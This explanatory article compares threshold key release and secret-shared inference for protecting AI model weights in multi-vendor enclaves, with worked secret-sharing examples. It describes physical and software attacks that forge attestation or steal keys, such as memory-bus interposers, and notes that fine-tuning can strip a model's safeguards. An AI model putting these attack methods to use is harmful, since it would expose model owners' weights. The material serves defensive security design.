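# Two ways to split trust over model weights between enclaves: threshold key release and secret-shared inference

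## What are the two designs, and what are they meant to protect?

Threshold key release and secret-shared inference are two ways to run a large AI model on computers that the model's owner does not fully trust. Both are meant to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Both rely on enclaves, parts of a machine whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. They spread trust over enclaves from several chip makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not necessarily expose the weights. Threshold key release splits the key that decrypts the weights, while secret-shared inference splits the weights themselves and never reassembles them.

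Three parties matter in both designs. The model owner holds the weights and wants no one else to have them. The operator runs the machines, and may be a cloud company or a customer with its own data centre. The chip vendors, such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, build the enclaves into their processors and vouch for them with cryptographic signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and an AI developer, adds the users, who want to keep their prompts private. Protecting prompts is a separate goal from protecting weights, and a system can pursue either one alone.

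### Why weights are worth stealing

A large language model consists of its weights, up to a few trillion of them, and an architecture, which fixes the order and layout of the calculations that use them. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, singled out the weights because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

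Theft also removes the owner's control over how the model is used. Many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, and further training on a relatively small number of examples can remove them while leaving the model's capabilities intact (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Priorities*). A thief with the weights can therefore make an unrestricted copy and pass it on, whereas a user who tricks a hosted model with a prompt only gets around its safeguards temporarily.

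It is hard to know how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, since copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and data on a network, but not the weights of a running model. To produce a token, a processor multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the prompt, which requires the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, would remove this need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights therefore stay in memory in plaintext for as long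 as the model is in service. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who can read them on an unprotected machine: the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), another tenant with enough privileges, or someone with physical access.

### Enclaves, measurement and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), closes part of this gap. Intel's SGX protects a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system do not have, and the hardware detects attempts to tamper with that memory. Debugging is turned off so that the operator cannot use it to watch the program run.

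The operator could still lie about what is running, and attestation lets others detect this. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement, and changing a single byte of the software changes it. The hardware puts the measurement in a document and signs it with a key whose authenticity traces back to the vendor's root key. A remote party, such as the model owner, checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it expects. The document can also include a public key that the enclave has just generated. Anyone who encrypts a message with that key knows that only this enclave, running this program, can read it.

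A matching measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is sound. Buggy code can still leak the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the owner to audit the source code and then confirm that the compiled program matches it, for instance by rebuilding it and comparing the results. The arrangement also depends on the vendor keeping its signing keys secret, because anyone who steals a key from the vendor's chain can produce valid-looking attestation for an enclave that does not exist.

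### The data key, the wrapping key and the GPU

The owner encrypts the weight files with a symmetric key, the data key, and then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key. The wrapped data key can be stored with the files. The owner can then change who is able to open the files by rewrapping the data key, which is only a few bytes, instead of re-encrypting the files, which may run to terabytes.

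In the usual arrangement, a single key management service holds the wrapping key. The enclave sends the service an attestation document and the wrapped data key. The service checks the document, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's fresh public key and sends it back. This makes the service a single point of failure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, edits one policy and decrypts the weights without using an enclave.

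Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory, so the protected boundary must include them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this. The GPU starts with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU establish a shared session key, and the virtual machine then checks the GPU's attestation before any program runs on the GPU. Because the GPU cannot access the virtual machine's protected memory, the driver encrypts the data and puts it in an unprotected staging area called the bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it from there. Newer processors can instead encrypt the connection itself, which removes the need for the bounce buffer.

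The GPU signs its attestation with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a procedure in which the virtual machine receives the model's decryption keys only after a verification service examines the evidence from the processor and the GPU together.

How much this covers depends on the GPU generation. Hopper, the older one, does not encrypt traffic between GPUs, and according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the memory of the Hopper H100 is also unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, neither generation defends against sophisticated physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study of the H100, notes that outsiders can hardly evaluate the protection because NVIDIA discloses so little of the design.

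According to the same study, a confidential GPU needs a processor with its own enclave. An enclave for a large model therefore usually involves two vendors, but this does not divide trust between them. The weights pass in plaintext through the protected memory of both chips, so breaking either one can be enough to expose them.

### Why several vendors, and how to split a secret

Gekker and colleagues write that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries, and that even an advanced deployment depends on dozens of components, any of which can expose the weights if it fails. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *TeeDAO*, call reliance on a single kind of enclave a central point of attack, and propose using several kinds together. The messaging service Signal does this in SVR3, its system for recovering users' keys, which spreads pieces of each secret across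 enclaves from different manufacturers and across different cloud providers.

The reasoning depends on each make of enclave requiring its own exploit. Published attacks give this some support. Researchers have broken Intel's SGX largely through speculative execution and side channels, and AMD's SEV through weaknesses in its memory encryption. But these different histories do not prove that failures are independent, and an attacker with enough money can work on exploits for two vendors' enclaves at the same time.

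Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that fewer than a set number of them reveal nothing about it. Each enclave can then hold a share that is useless on its own. Copying the whole secret into several enclaves would be less secure than keeping it in one, because any of them could leak it.

The simplest kind of secret sharing is additive. Take a weight stored as one byte, a number from 0 to 255, say 77. The shares use arithmetic modulo 256, which wraps around to 0 after 255. The owner draws a random number from the same range, say 200, and gives it to enclave A. Enclave B gets 77 − 200 = −123, which is 133 modulo 256. The two shares add up to 333, which is 77 modulo 256. Enclave A's share is random and unrelated to the weight. Enclave B can't work out the weight from its share either, because 133 fits a weight of 0 if A holds 123, a weight of 1 if A holds 124, and so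 on through all 256 possibilities, which are equally likely. More computing power does not help, because neither share on its own contains any information about the weight.

Additive sharing needs every share, so the loss of one destroys the secret. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, gave a scheme in which any *k* of *n* shares rebuild the secret while *k* − 1 reveal nothing; the number *k* is the threshold. For a threshold of 2 it uses a straight line, which two points determine and one does not. Suppose the secret is 5, there are three enclaves, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and forms

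f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17).

The secret is the value at x = 0, and the three shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Any two recover the 5:

- From 8 and 11, the line rises by 3 in one step, and one step back from 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5.
- From 11 and 14, the rise is again 3, and two steps back from 11 give 11 − 6 = 5.
- From 8 and 14, the line rises by 6 in two steps, hence by 3 in one, and 8 − 3 = 5.

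An enclave with only the 8 cannot narrow down the secret, because a line can be drawn from its point to each of the 17 possible values. A higher threshold *k* replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which *k* points determine. A real key is a far larger number, so the same method requires either a larger modulus or splitting the key into pieces and sharing each one.

In both schemes, a share is as large as the secret. Each enclave holds only 32 bytes when the secret is a 256-bit key, but when the secret is a large model's weights, each enclave must compute on a share at least as large as the model.

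### Computing without rebuilding the secret

Multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a function of secret-shared data while learning only the output. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two shared numbers.

Each protocol is designed to withstand a particular kind of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from everything it sees. A malicious adversary may also deviate from the protocol, for example by sending false values to try to learn secrets from the replies. A protocol that is secure only against semi-honest adversaries can fail completely against malicious ones.

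Xu and colleagues distinguish an attacker who controls only the host machine from one who breaks the enclave itself. The first can delay or withhold the enclave's messages, but does not learn what the enclave holds and cannot change its program. The second obtains the enclave's shares and signing keys, and can make it send anything. An enclave can therefore count as an honest party, though sometimes a silent one, unless it is broken, in which case it has to count as malicious.

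### The two designs, from storage to the first token

In threshold key release, the owner encrypts the weight files with a data key, encrypts that key with a wrapping key, and splits the wrapping key among share holders, which are enclaves on chips from different vendors. The encrypted files and the encrypted data key stay in the operator's ordinary storage. To start the model, the operator boots an inference enclave, usually a confidential virtual machine with GPUs attached, which sends its attestation evidence to the share holders. Each share holder checks the evidence independently and, if it passes, returns its share of the wrapping key, encrypted for that enclave alone. Once the inference enclave has enough shares, say 2 of 3, it rebuilds the wrapping key, decrypts the data key, uses that to decrypt the files, and loads the weights into GPU memory. The GPUs then compute on plaintext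 weights, as in ordinary inference, without further help from the share holders.

In secret-shared inference, the owner splits every weight into shares, much as with the 77 above, before anything leaves its own machines. No machine holds the unsplit weights after that. The operator stores a separate encrypted file of shares for each compute enclave, and the enclaves run on chips from different vendors. Each enclave attests itself to the owner, receives the key to its own file and loads its shares. The prompt also reaches the enclaves as shares. They go through the model layer by layer, each calculating on its own shares and exchanging masked values with the others when the protocol requires it. At the end, each holds a share of the result, and they combine only these final shares to produce the first token. They repeat the whole exchange for the next token.

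Put shortly, threshold key release splits the permission to decrypt, and secret-shared inference splits the weights during use.

The difference matters because of the attacker both designs have to face. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host software, the network and the storage with the encrypted files, whether through a break-in or an insider. The two designs also assume the attacker can break all of one vendor's enclaves at once, since a flaw in a chip's design is present in every copy, but cannot break two vendors' enclaves at the same time.

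Such an adversary learns nothing from a single share holder, because one key share is below the threshold and reveals no more than the lone 8 in the example. But if the broken vendor is the one that protects the inference enclave, the adversary can get the plaintext weights. Secret-shared inference has no enclave that holds the plaintext weights, but it requires the vendors' machines to exchange messages for every token.

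Neither design protects copies of the weights left on the training cluster or in a poorly secured backup, and neither stops someone from collecting the model's answers to imitate it. They also don't guarantee service, because an operator who cannot read the weights can still switch off the machines.

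## How is a weight key released by a threshold of enclaves?

Threshold key release modifies the usual scheme, in which a single server holds the wrapping key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the single-server scheme as a reference design in June 2025.

The inference enclave in this design has no network connection of its own. Ordinary programs on the host start it, fetch the encrypted weight files and relay its messages through a fixed tunnel. The enclave uses that tunnel to open an encrypted connection to the key server and present its attestation document. The server returns the data key encrypted with the enclave's fresh public key, so the host relays the reply but cannot read it.

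The enclave program is a generic loader that the owner, the operator and the users can inspect. It contains no secrets, because reverse engineering would expose them, so the key has to reach the enclave after it starts.

### Where the key server can stand

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key server. The most convenient is the cloud provider's key management service, in the model owner's account. Such services often have ready-made rules that admit only a particular enclave. But the provider can reach the server physically and over the network, and a thief who takes over the owner's account can rewrite the rules.

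The owner can instead run the server on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. A thief who controls the inference provider's systems can then no longer use that control to edit the policy. But the server's traffic crosses an outside network, and the owner has to build a server that protects its keys and validates attestation documents correctly. A validation mistake could let an attacker substitute a malicious enclave and still receive the key.

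The last option is to run the key server inside the inference enclave, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. This removes the outside traffic, but the engineering burden remains and storing the key becomes a problem. Some virtual-machine enclaves have neither persistent storage nor a confidential source of randomness that produces the same numbers after a restart. Such an enclave must stay on permanently to keep the key in its encrypted memory, and a power cut would destroy the key.

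Wherever the server is located, that one machine can release the key by itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption and, for particularly risky models, keeping the server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. Keeping the server offline gives an attacker less time to break in, but an attacker who breaks in while it is connected still gets the whole key.

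### Setting up the share holders

Threshold key release replaces the server with *n* share holders, any *k* of which can release the key. Suppose there are three holders, one each on Intel, AMD and Amazon Nitro hardware, with a threshold of 2. A thief who breaks one holder learns nothing about the key, and the model can still start if one holder is down. With a threshold of 3, the thief would have to break all three, but the model could not start if any holder were down.

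The owner first attests the holders, just as a key server attests an inference enclave. It then generates the wrapping key and uses it to wrap the data key. Next, it splits the wrapping key into three shares with Shamir's scheme and sends one to each holder, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it. Finally, it erases the wrapping key. Until then, the complete key is on the owner's machine, and a copy left in a log or backup would let someone unwrap the data key without the holders.

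Distributed key generation avoids this exposure. Each holder *i* picks its own random polynomial fᵢ and sends the value fᵢ(j) to holder *j*, which adds up the values for its own number:

sⱼ = f₁(j) + f₂(j) + f₃(j).

The three sums are shares of the polynomial F = f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Its secret, F(0), is the wrapping key, which no machine has ever computed. Because the owner can't encrypt with a key that no machine holds, the holders use a key pair. They share the private key among themselves and publish the public key, which the owner uses to wrap the data key.

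In *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography*, Haller, Leinweber and colleagues (2026) begin setup by having every pair of enclaves attest to each other. The participants must also agree on exactly one enclave per participant. If almost half of the participants may be corrupt, reaching that agreement requires a network with a known limit on delays. Without such a limit, fewer than a third may be corrupt, so with three holders, none may be. A weight owner can avoid this problem by publishing the list of holders itself.

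Each holder also stores a policy that lists the measurements of approved inference programs, the oldest acceptable firmware and the vendors' root keys. Control over this policy matters as much as control over the shares, because an administrator who can edit it on two of the three holders can, without breaking any chip, approve a program that leaks the key. The holders therefore need separate administrators, or must accept a policy change only when several people have signed it.

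The owner also has to remove enclave programs from the policy as they are retired. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could start a retired program with a known flaw and use it to obtain the key. With a threshold of 2 out of 3, the owner has to remove that program's measurement from the policies of at least two holders, because any two that still accept it can release the key.

### From the request to the loaded weights

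To start the model, the operator boots the inference enclave, which generates a fresh key pair and asks each holder for a challenge, a single-use random number. The processor then signs a report that covers the enclave's measurement, the challenges and the public key, and the GPU supplies its own evidence. The challenges stop an attacker from replaying an old report. An attacker who forwards a genuine report can't read the holders' replies, because they are encrypted to the public key in the report and only the enclave that generated the key pair can decrypt them.

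Each holder checks the report for itself, starting with the signature. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a vendor knows each machine's attestation key, or the secret behind it, and certifies that key under its own root. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, explains that AMD's root key, kept in dedicated security hardware, signs a key for each processor family, which in turn signs a key for each chip. The chip's key depends on its firmware version, so a holder can tell from the certificate whether the machine runs outdated firmware. The holder then compares the measurement with its list and confirms that debugging is off, that the challenge is one it issued and has not been used before, and that the vendor has not revoked any certificate.

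Three separate checks protect against one broken or misconfigured holder. They are not independent evidence about the inference enclave's hardware, because every holder traces the same report to the same vendor's root. The AMD primer reports that researchers used software alone to extract the seed of the chip key from AMD's Milan processors, which let them forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. AMD has patched the flaw they used, but a forged report of this kind would pass every holder's check. Holders that run the same verification code also share its bugs, which is a reason to have a different team write each holder's code.

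Once a holder has accepted the inference enclave's attestation, it encrypts its share with the enclave's public key and returns it through the host. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI inference whose results others can verify, uses the same sequence of attestation, share release and rebuilding. In its design, the enclave and the key servers attest to each other. Checking the key servers matters for weights too, because an impostor that supplied all the shares could choose the key and make the enclave load a different model.

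Two shares are enough to interpolate the wrapping key. For holders 1 and 2, the key is 2s₁ − s₂. With the shares 8 and 11 from the earlier example, that is 16 − 11 = 5. The enclave can then unwrap the data key, decrypt the weight files and load the weights into the GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and that model weights are large enough to come closer to that limit than most files. Each model should therefore have its own data key.

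The enclave then overwrites both keys. In *EigenAI* it does this when its task ends. Erasing the keys protects anything else they would open, such as a second model under the same wrapping key, but not the decrypted weights, which an inference enclave has to keep in memory for as long as it serves the model. Because the keys are erased, the enclave must ask the holders again after every restart. The owner can therefore prevent new starts by instructing two holders to refuse, although copies of the model that are already running will keep running.

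### Rebuilding the wrapping key, or using it in pieces

In the scheme described so far, the inference enclave briefly holds the complete wrapping key. Threshold decryption avoids this by having the holders apply their shares directly to the wrapped data key and return the results. The enclave then combines these results to recover the data key.

The earlier numbers can show how. The private wrapping key is 5, and holders 1 and 2 have the shares 8 and 11. Calculate with powers of 9 modulo 103, which repeat after 17 steps. The public key is 9⁵ = 30. To wrap the data key, the owner picks a random number, say 6, and computes two values:

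- 9⁶ = 64, which it stores next to the wrapped data key;
- 30⁶ = 93, from which it derives the key that encrypts the data key, and which it then erases.

Anyone with the private key could recover the 93 as 64⁵. The holders do it in pieces. Holder 1 returns 64⁸ = 13 and holder 2 returns 64¹¹ = 14. The enclave combines them with the same factors as before, 2 and −1, which now serve as exponents:

13² ÷ 14 = 93 (mod 103).

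The division holds because 13² and 93 × 14 both leave the remainder 66. The private key, 5, has not appeared on any machine. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can feasibly work back from an answer such as 14 to a share such as 11. The holders must still encrypt their answers for the enclave, since an eavesdropper with both answers could also compute 93.

In both variants, the inference enclave ends up holding the data key and the weights, so a thief who breaks into it gets both. If the enclave rebuilds the wrapping key, the thief also gets that key and can decrypt every data key ever wrapped with it, without contacting the holders or appearing in their logs. In threshold decryption, each answer from a holder works for only one wrapped data key. This helps an owner a good deal if many models share a wrapping key, but only a little if each model version has its own.

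Rebuilding can protect the weights for longer because its wrapping key can be symmetric, whereas threshold decryption as described here uses public-key encryption that a large quantum computer would break. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may copy encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. Rebuilding withstands this attack only if the messages that carry the shares also use quantum-resistant encryption.

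### Catching false shares

A thief who controls one holder cannot rebuild the key but can send a false share, which makes the combined key wrong. To let the enclave detect this, Haller and colleagues use encryption with key commitment, which binds each ciphertext to a single key so that decryption with any other key fails visibly. The enclave can then try other combinations of shares. With three holders there are only three pairs, and if one holder is lying, only the pair without it works. The search becomes infeasible in large groups, because there are almost 5 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 65 holders out of 129.

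The enclave can also test each share as it arrives. During setup, every holder publishes a validity key, which in the small example is 9 raised to the power of its share. For holder 1 this is 9⁸ = 34. If that holder later returns 10 instead of 8, the enclave computes 9¹⁰ = 76, which does not match 34, and rejects the share. In threshold decryption the enclave never sees the share, so the holder must attach a zero-knowledge proof that it used the right share, without revealing it. Shamir's shares alone hide the secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but once validity keys are public, secrecy depends on how hard it is to compute the shares from them.

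Checking zero-knowledge proofs takes time, and Haller and colleagues built a software library, SpliTEE, to find out how much of that time enclaves can save. (An unrelated system for running language models in enclaves has the same name.) In its split-key variant, each enclave holds a share of the key and signs the result it computes with that share. A valid signature shows that the attested program produced the result, so the recipient needs no zero-knowledge proof. A thief who breaks an enclave can sign false results, but the key stays secret, and the recipients can still find the compromised enclave by searching through the combinations.

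In the common-key variant, every enclave holds the complete key and uses it only after enough participants have signed the request. One broken enclave therefore exposes the key. Spreading the enclaves over three vendors would increase the risk, because a flaw in any one vendor's product would be enough to expose the key.

Haller and colleagues compared both variants with standard threshold schemes that use no enclaves, on 20 servers with Intel SGX and in groups of 3 to 129 participants.

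| Operation | Speedup, common key | Speedup, split key |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption | 1.4 to 2.2 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| Threshold signatures | 20.7 to 27.5 times | 2.2 to 4 times |
| Shared random numbers | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 2 times, from 17 participants |

Only encryption matters for releasing a weight key, and its speedups were smallest in the group of three, at 1.4 and 1.2 times. Such savings are useful to systems that run threshold operations constantly, such as blockchains. A weight owner runs one operation each time a model starts, so it has no good reason to put the complete key in every enclave, and it can also accept the extra computation of zero-knowledge proofs. The experiment used only Intel enclaves, so it doesn't show how a mixed group would perform.

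### Making old leaks useless

Over several years, a thief might break an Intel holder, lose access when Intel fixes the flaw, and later break an AMD holder. The two stolen shares would give the thief the key, even though the thief never controlled both holders at once. Share refresh prevents this by changing all the shares without changing the secret.

To refresh the shares, each holder picks a random polynomial whose value at 0 is 0 and sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's number. Each holder adds the values it receives to its share and erases the old share. Suppose the polynomials in the small example add up to 4x. The shares 8, 11 and 14 then become 12, 2 and 9 (mod 17). The new shares lie on the line 5 + 7x, so any two of them still give 5. A thief who combines the old share of holder 1 with the new share of holder 2 gets 2 × 8 − 2 = 14 instead of 5.

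Shares stolen before a refresh can't be combined with shares stolen after it, so the thief must compromise two holders between one refresh and the next. An owner who learns of a flaw in one vendor's enclaves can patch those machines and refresh the shares immediately. Xu and colleagues describe protocols of this kind that also restore the share of a holder that was offline and move the shares to a new group of holders. This helps enclaves that keep secrets only in memory, because a holder that loses its share in a restart can get a new one from the others.

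Refreshing does not help if the full wrapping key has already leaked. This is another argument for threshold decryption, in which the full key never exists in one place and so cannot leak from an inference enclave.

### What companies offered in 2026

NVIDIA publishes reference architectures for running protected models on other people's machines. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for virtual machines, a single key-release authority applies the model provider's policy and hands out the keys. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the architecture does not cover. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes, the widely used system for managing software containers, also has a single authority and does not cover a compromised administrator.

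Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental project with the Tinfoil community. The model provider packs its weights in an encrypted container image, and the enclave receives the private key once attestation succeeds. Red Hat does not describe splitting that key.

The Weight Custody Manifest is an open specification from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, still in developer preview in September 2026. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explained it that month in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. It is signed by the model's builder and by the custodian, who operates the key-release service, called the key broker. The broker accepts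 only a manifest it has fixed in advance, so a requester cannot supply its own policy. The broker then issues a single-use challenge, checks the evidence and encrypts the key for the enclave that supplied the evidence.

Unlike the 2025 reference design, the specification makes authorization expire. The enclave must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe its key. Siddique cautions that a Python program changing its status to "expired" does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The rule also works only if the enclave still runs its approved program, and it does not stop a thief who has already copied the weights from using them.

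Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration, however, runs as one ordinary Python process with invented evidence and a placeholder key, and the 91 public test cases skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

The specification requires two parties to sign the manifest that sets the policy, but it lets a single broker release the whole key. An owner could probably extend it to a threshold by giving several brokers the same manifest and one key share each. *EigenAI* does use a threshold of servers in a key management network, but the key they share protects application data rather than weights. Signal's SVR3 spreads its users' secrets across enclaves from different vendors. None of these systems splits a weight key across chip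 vendors, although the parts needed to do so exist.

### Does the key have to stay inside the inference enclave?

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that, at these levels, RAND requires the key for the weights to originate and stay in an enclave. They conclude that this effectively means running the key server inside the inference enclave.

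Share holders on other machines do not meet that condition if it refers to one particular enclave. If the purpose is to keep the key out of all unprotected memory, they can meet it, but only if they create the wrapping key by distributed generation and an enclave generates the data key and encrypts the weights. Shares then leave an enclave only when encrypted for another attested enclave. An owner that deals the shares from an ordinary server does not meet the condition under either reading.

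The strict reading is hard to follow in practice because a large service runs the same model on many machines and restarts them. Either the key has to travel from one enclave to another, or every machine needs its own encrypted copy of the weights. Share holders give these key transfers a fixed procedure and a log, but they also add connections to secure and machines to maintain.

RAND also requires enclaves at these levels to resist physical attacks. No way of splitting the key can provide that resistance, because the inference enclave holds the plaintext weights however it obtained the key.

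## What can a thief take once plaintext weights sit in one enclave?

Once the share holders release the key, they no longer help protect the weights. The inference enclave decrypts the weights in the memory of its confidential virtual machine, copies them over a link to the GPUs, and keeps them in GPU memory while it serves the model. Different hardware protects the weights at each stage.

| Place | Encrypted? | Whose protection |
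|---|---|---|
| Files in storage | Yes | The model owner's data key |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Yes | Intel's or AMD's processor |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Yes | NVIDIA's driver and GPU |
| GPU memory | Not on Hopper; sources disagree about Blackwell | NVIDIA's access controls |
| Links between GPUs | Not on Hopper; yes on Blackwell | NVIDIA's GPUs |

### From CPU memory to the GPUs

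Someone who taps the wires between an Intel or AMD processor and its memory modules sees only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic. As *TEE Anchor* explains, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore recognise a recurring value without knowing the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX on PCs did not have this weakness. Intel gave up that protection in the server version to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

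The link to the GPU is better protected in this respect. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a counter that changes with every message, so the same weights sent twice look different. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined six data routes across this link on an H100. On some of them, an observer on the host could read command metadata or infer a transfer's size from its timing, but none of the confirmed leaks exposed weights. However, the weights travel by a route that NVIDIA's closed CUDA software controls, and the researchers could not determine how well it is protected.

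The weights are probably in plaintext in GPU memory, even on recent chips. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that Hopper and Blackwell control who may read this memory but do not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights at every use would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that Blackwell's B100 does encrypt its memory, but its authors could not test one. NVIDIA (2025) mentions memory encryption in its release notes for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, but not for the larger B200. An owner should therefore assume that the B200 holds the weights in plaintext unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

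Plaintext in GPU memory is still hard to reach. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from reading it, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that opening the package to probe it would very likely destroy the chip. The paper also reports a scan of the H100's control registers from the host, in which 1,042 fields, or 0.02 percent, still returned values with the protection on. NVIDIA has not published what most of these fields do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they matter.

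A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs and calls the lack of encryption a deliberate choice of speed over security. The attacker would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board. They might also gain little, because GPUs serving a model usually keep their own parts of the weights and exchange mostly intermediate results. Blackwell encrypts these links among up to eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack.

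### What the threshold stops, and what it leaves open

Until the key is released, a 2-of-3 threshold protects the weights if someone steals the stored files or compromises one holder's chip. It also protects them against a dishonest administrator of one holder, as long as different people administer the others.

Threshold key release does not protect the weights once an attacker breaks into the inference enclave, which can happen through software alone. The enclave runs a lot of ordinary software, including an operating system, a machine-learning library and code that reads prompts from strangers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in any program that parses incoming data could let an attacker run code inside the enclave. Attestation does not reveal such bugs. The attacker might be a user with no access to the machine, or the operator, who can send malformed replies to the enclave's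 network requests.

A thief inside the virtual machine can use the GPU driver to copy the weights out of the GPU, without a separate attack on the GPU. The virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, which decrypts data and returns it at the driver's request.

A busy service runs the same model on many machines, each with its own inference enclave or group of enclaves, and each replica holds a full plaintext copy of the weights. If the owner runs fifty replicas, the three share holders still protect a single key, but a thief can steal the whole model from any of the fifty. Jain and colleagues add that the weights in these copies stay unchanged for millions of requests, so a thief who can read only a little at a time can keep collecting pieces until the model is complete.

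### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, two research groups disclosed three cheap physical attacks on enclaves. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

A team at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer costing less than 50 euros. It works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The team used it to extract sensitive data from protected servers. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the work, the attack also defeats the firmware defences that vendors introduced after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same researchers.

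WireTap also targets DDR4 servers with SGX, but it only observes memory traffic. It recovers a key that lets the attacker sign SGX attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack's cost at under $1,000 and its duration at under 45 minutes.

TEE.fail extended this approach to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Their attack needs physical access and control of the operating system, and an operator has both. On Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, they extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation, even though Intel's own service rated the machines as fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on hardware with no enclave. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they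 recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

These experiments recovered keys rather than large amounts of memory. The TEE.fail equipment can monitor only one memory channel at a time, and nobody has shown that it could collect a model's weights directly. However, the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by analysing encrypted memory. Either way, a thief who can steal keys has little need to read the weights off the memory bus. In one test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps contract data confidential, and used it to obtain the whole network's master key. The inference enclave's fresh private key is a similar target, since anyone who has it can decrypt the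 shares the holders send.

The researchers took a genuine GPU attestation from another computer and presented it as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's attestation keys. This let them pass NVIDIA's checks while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any enclave protection.

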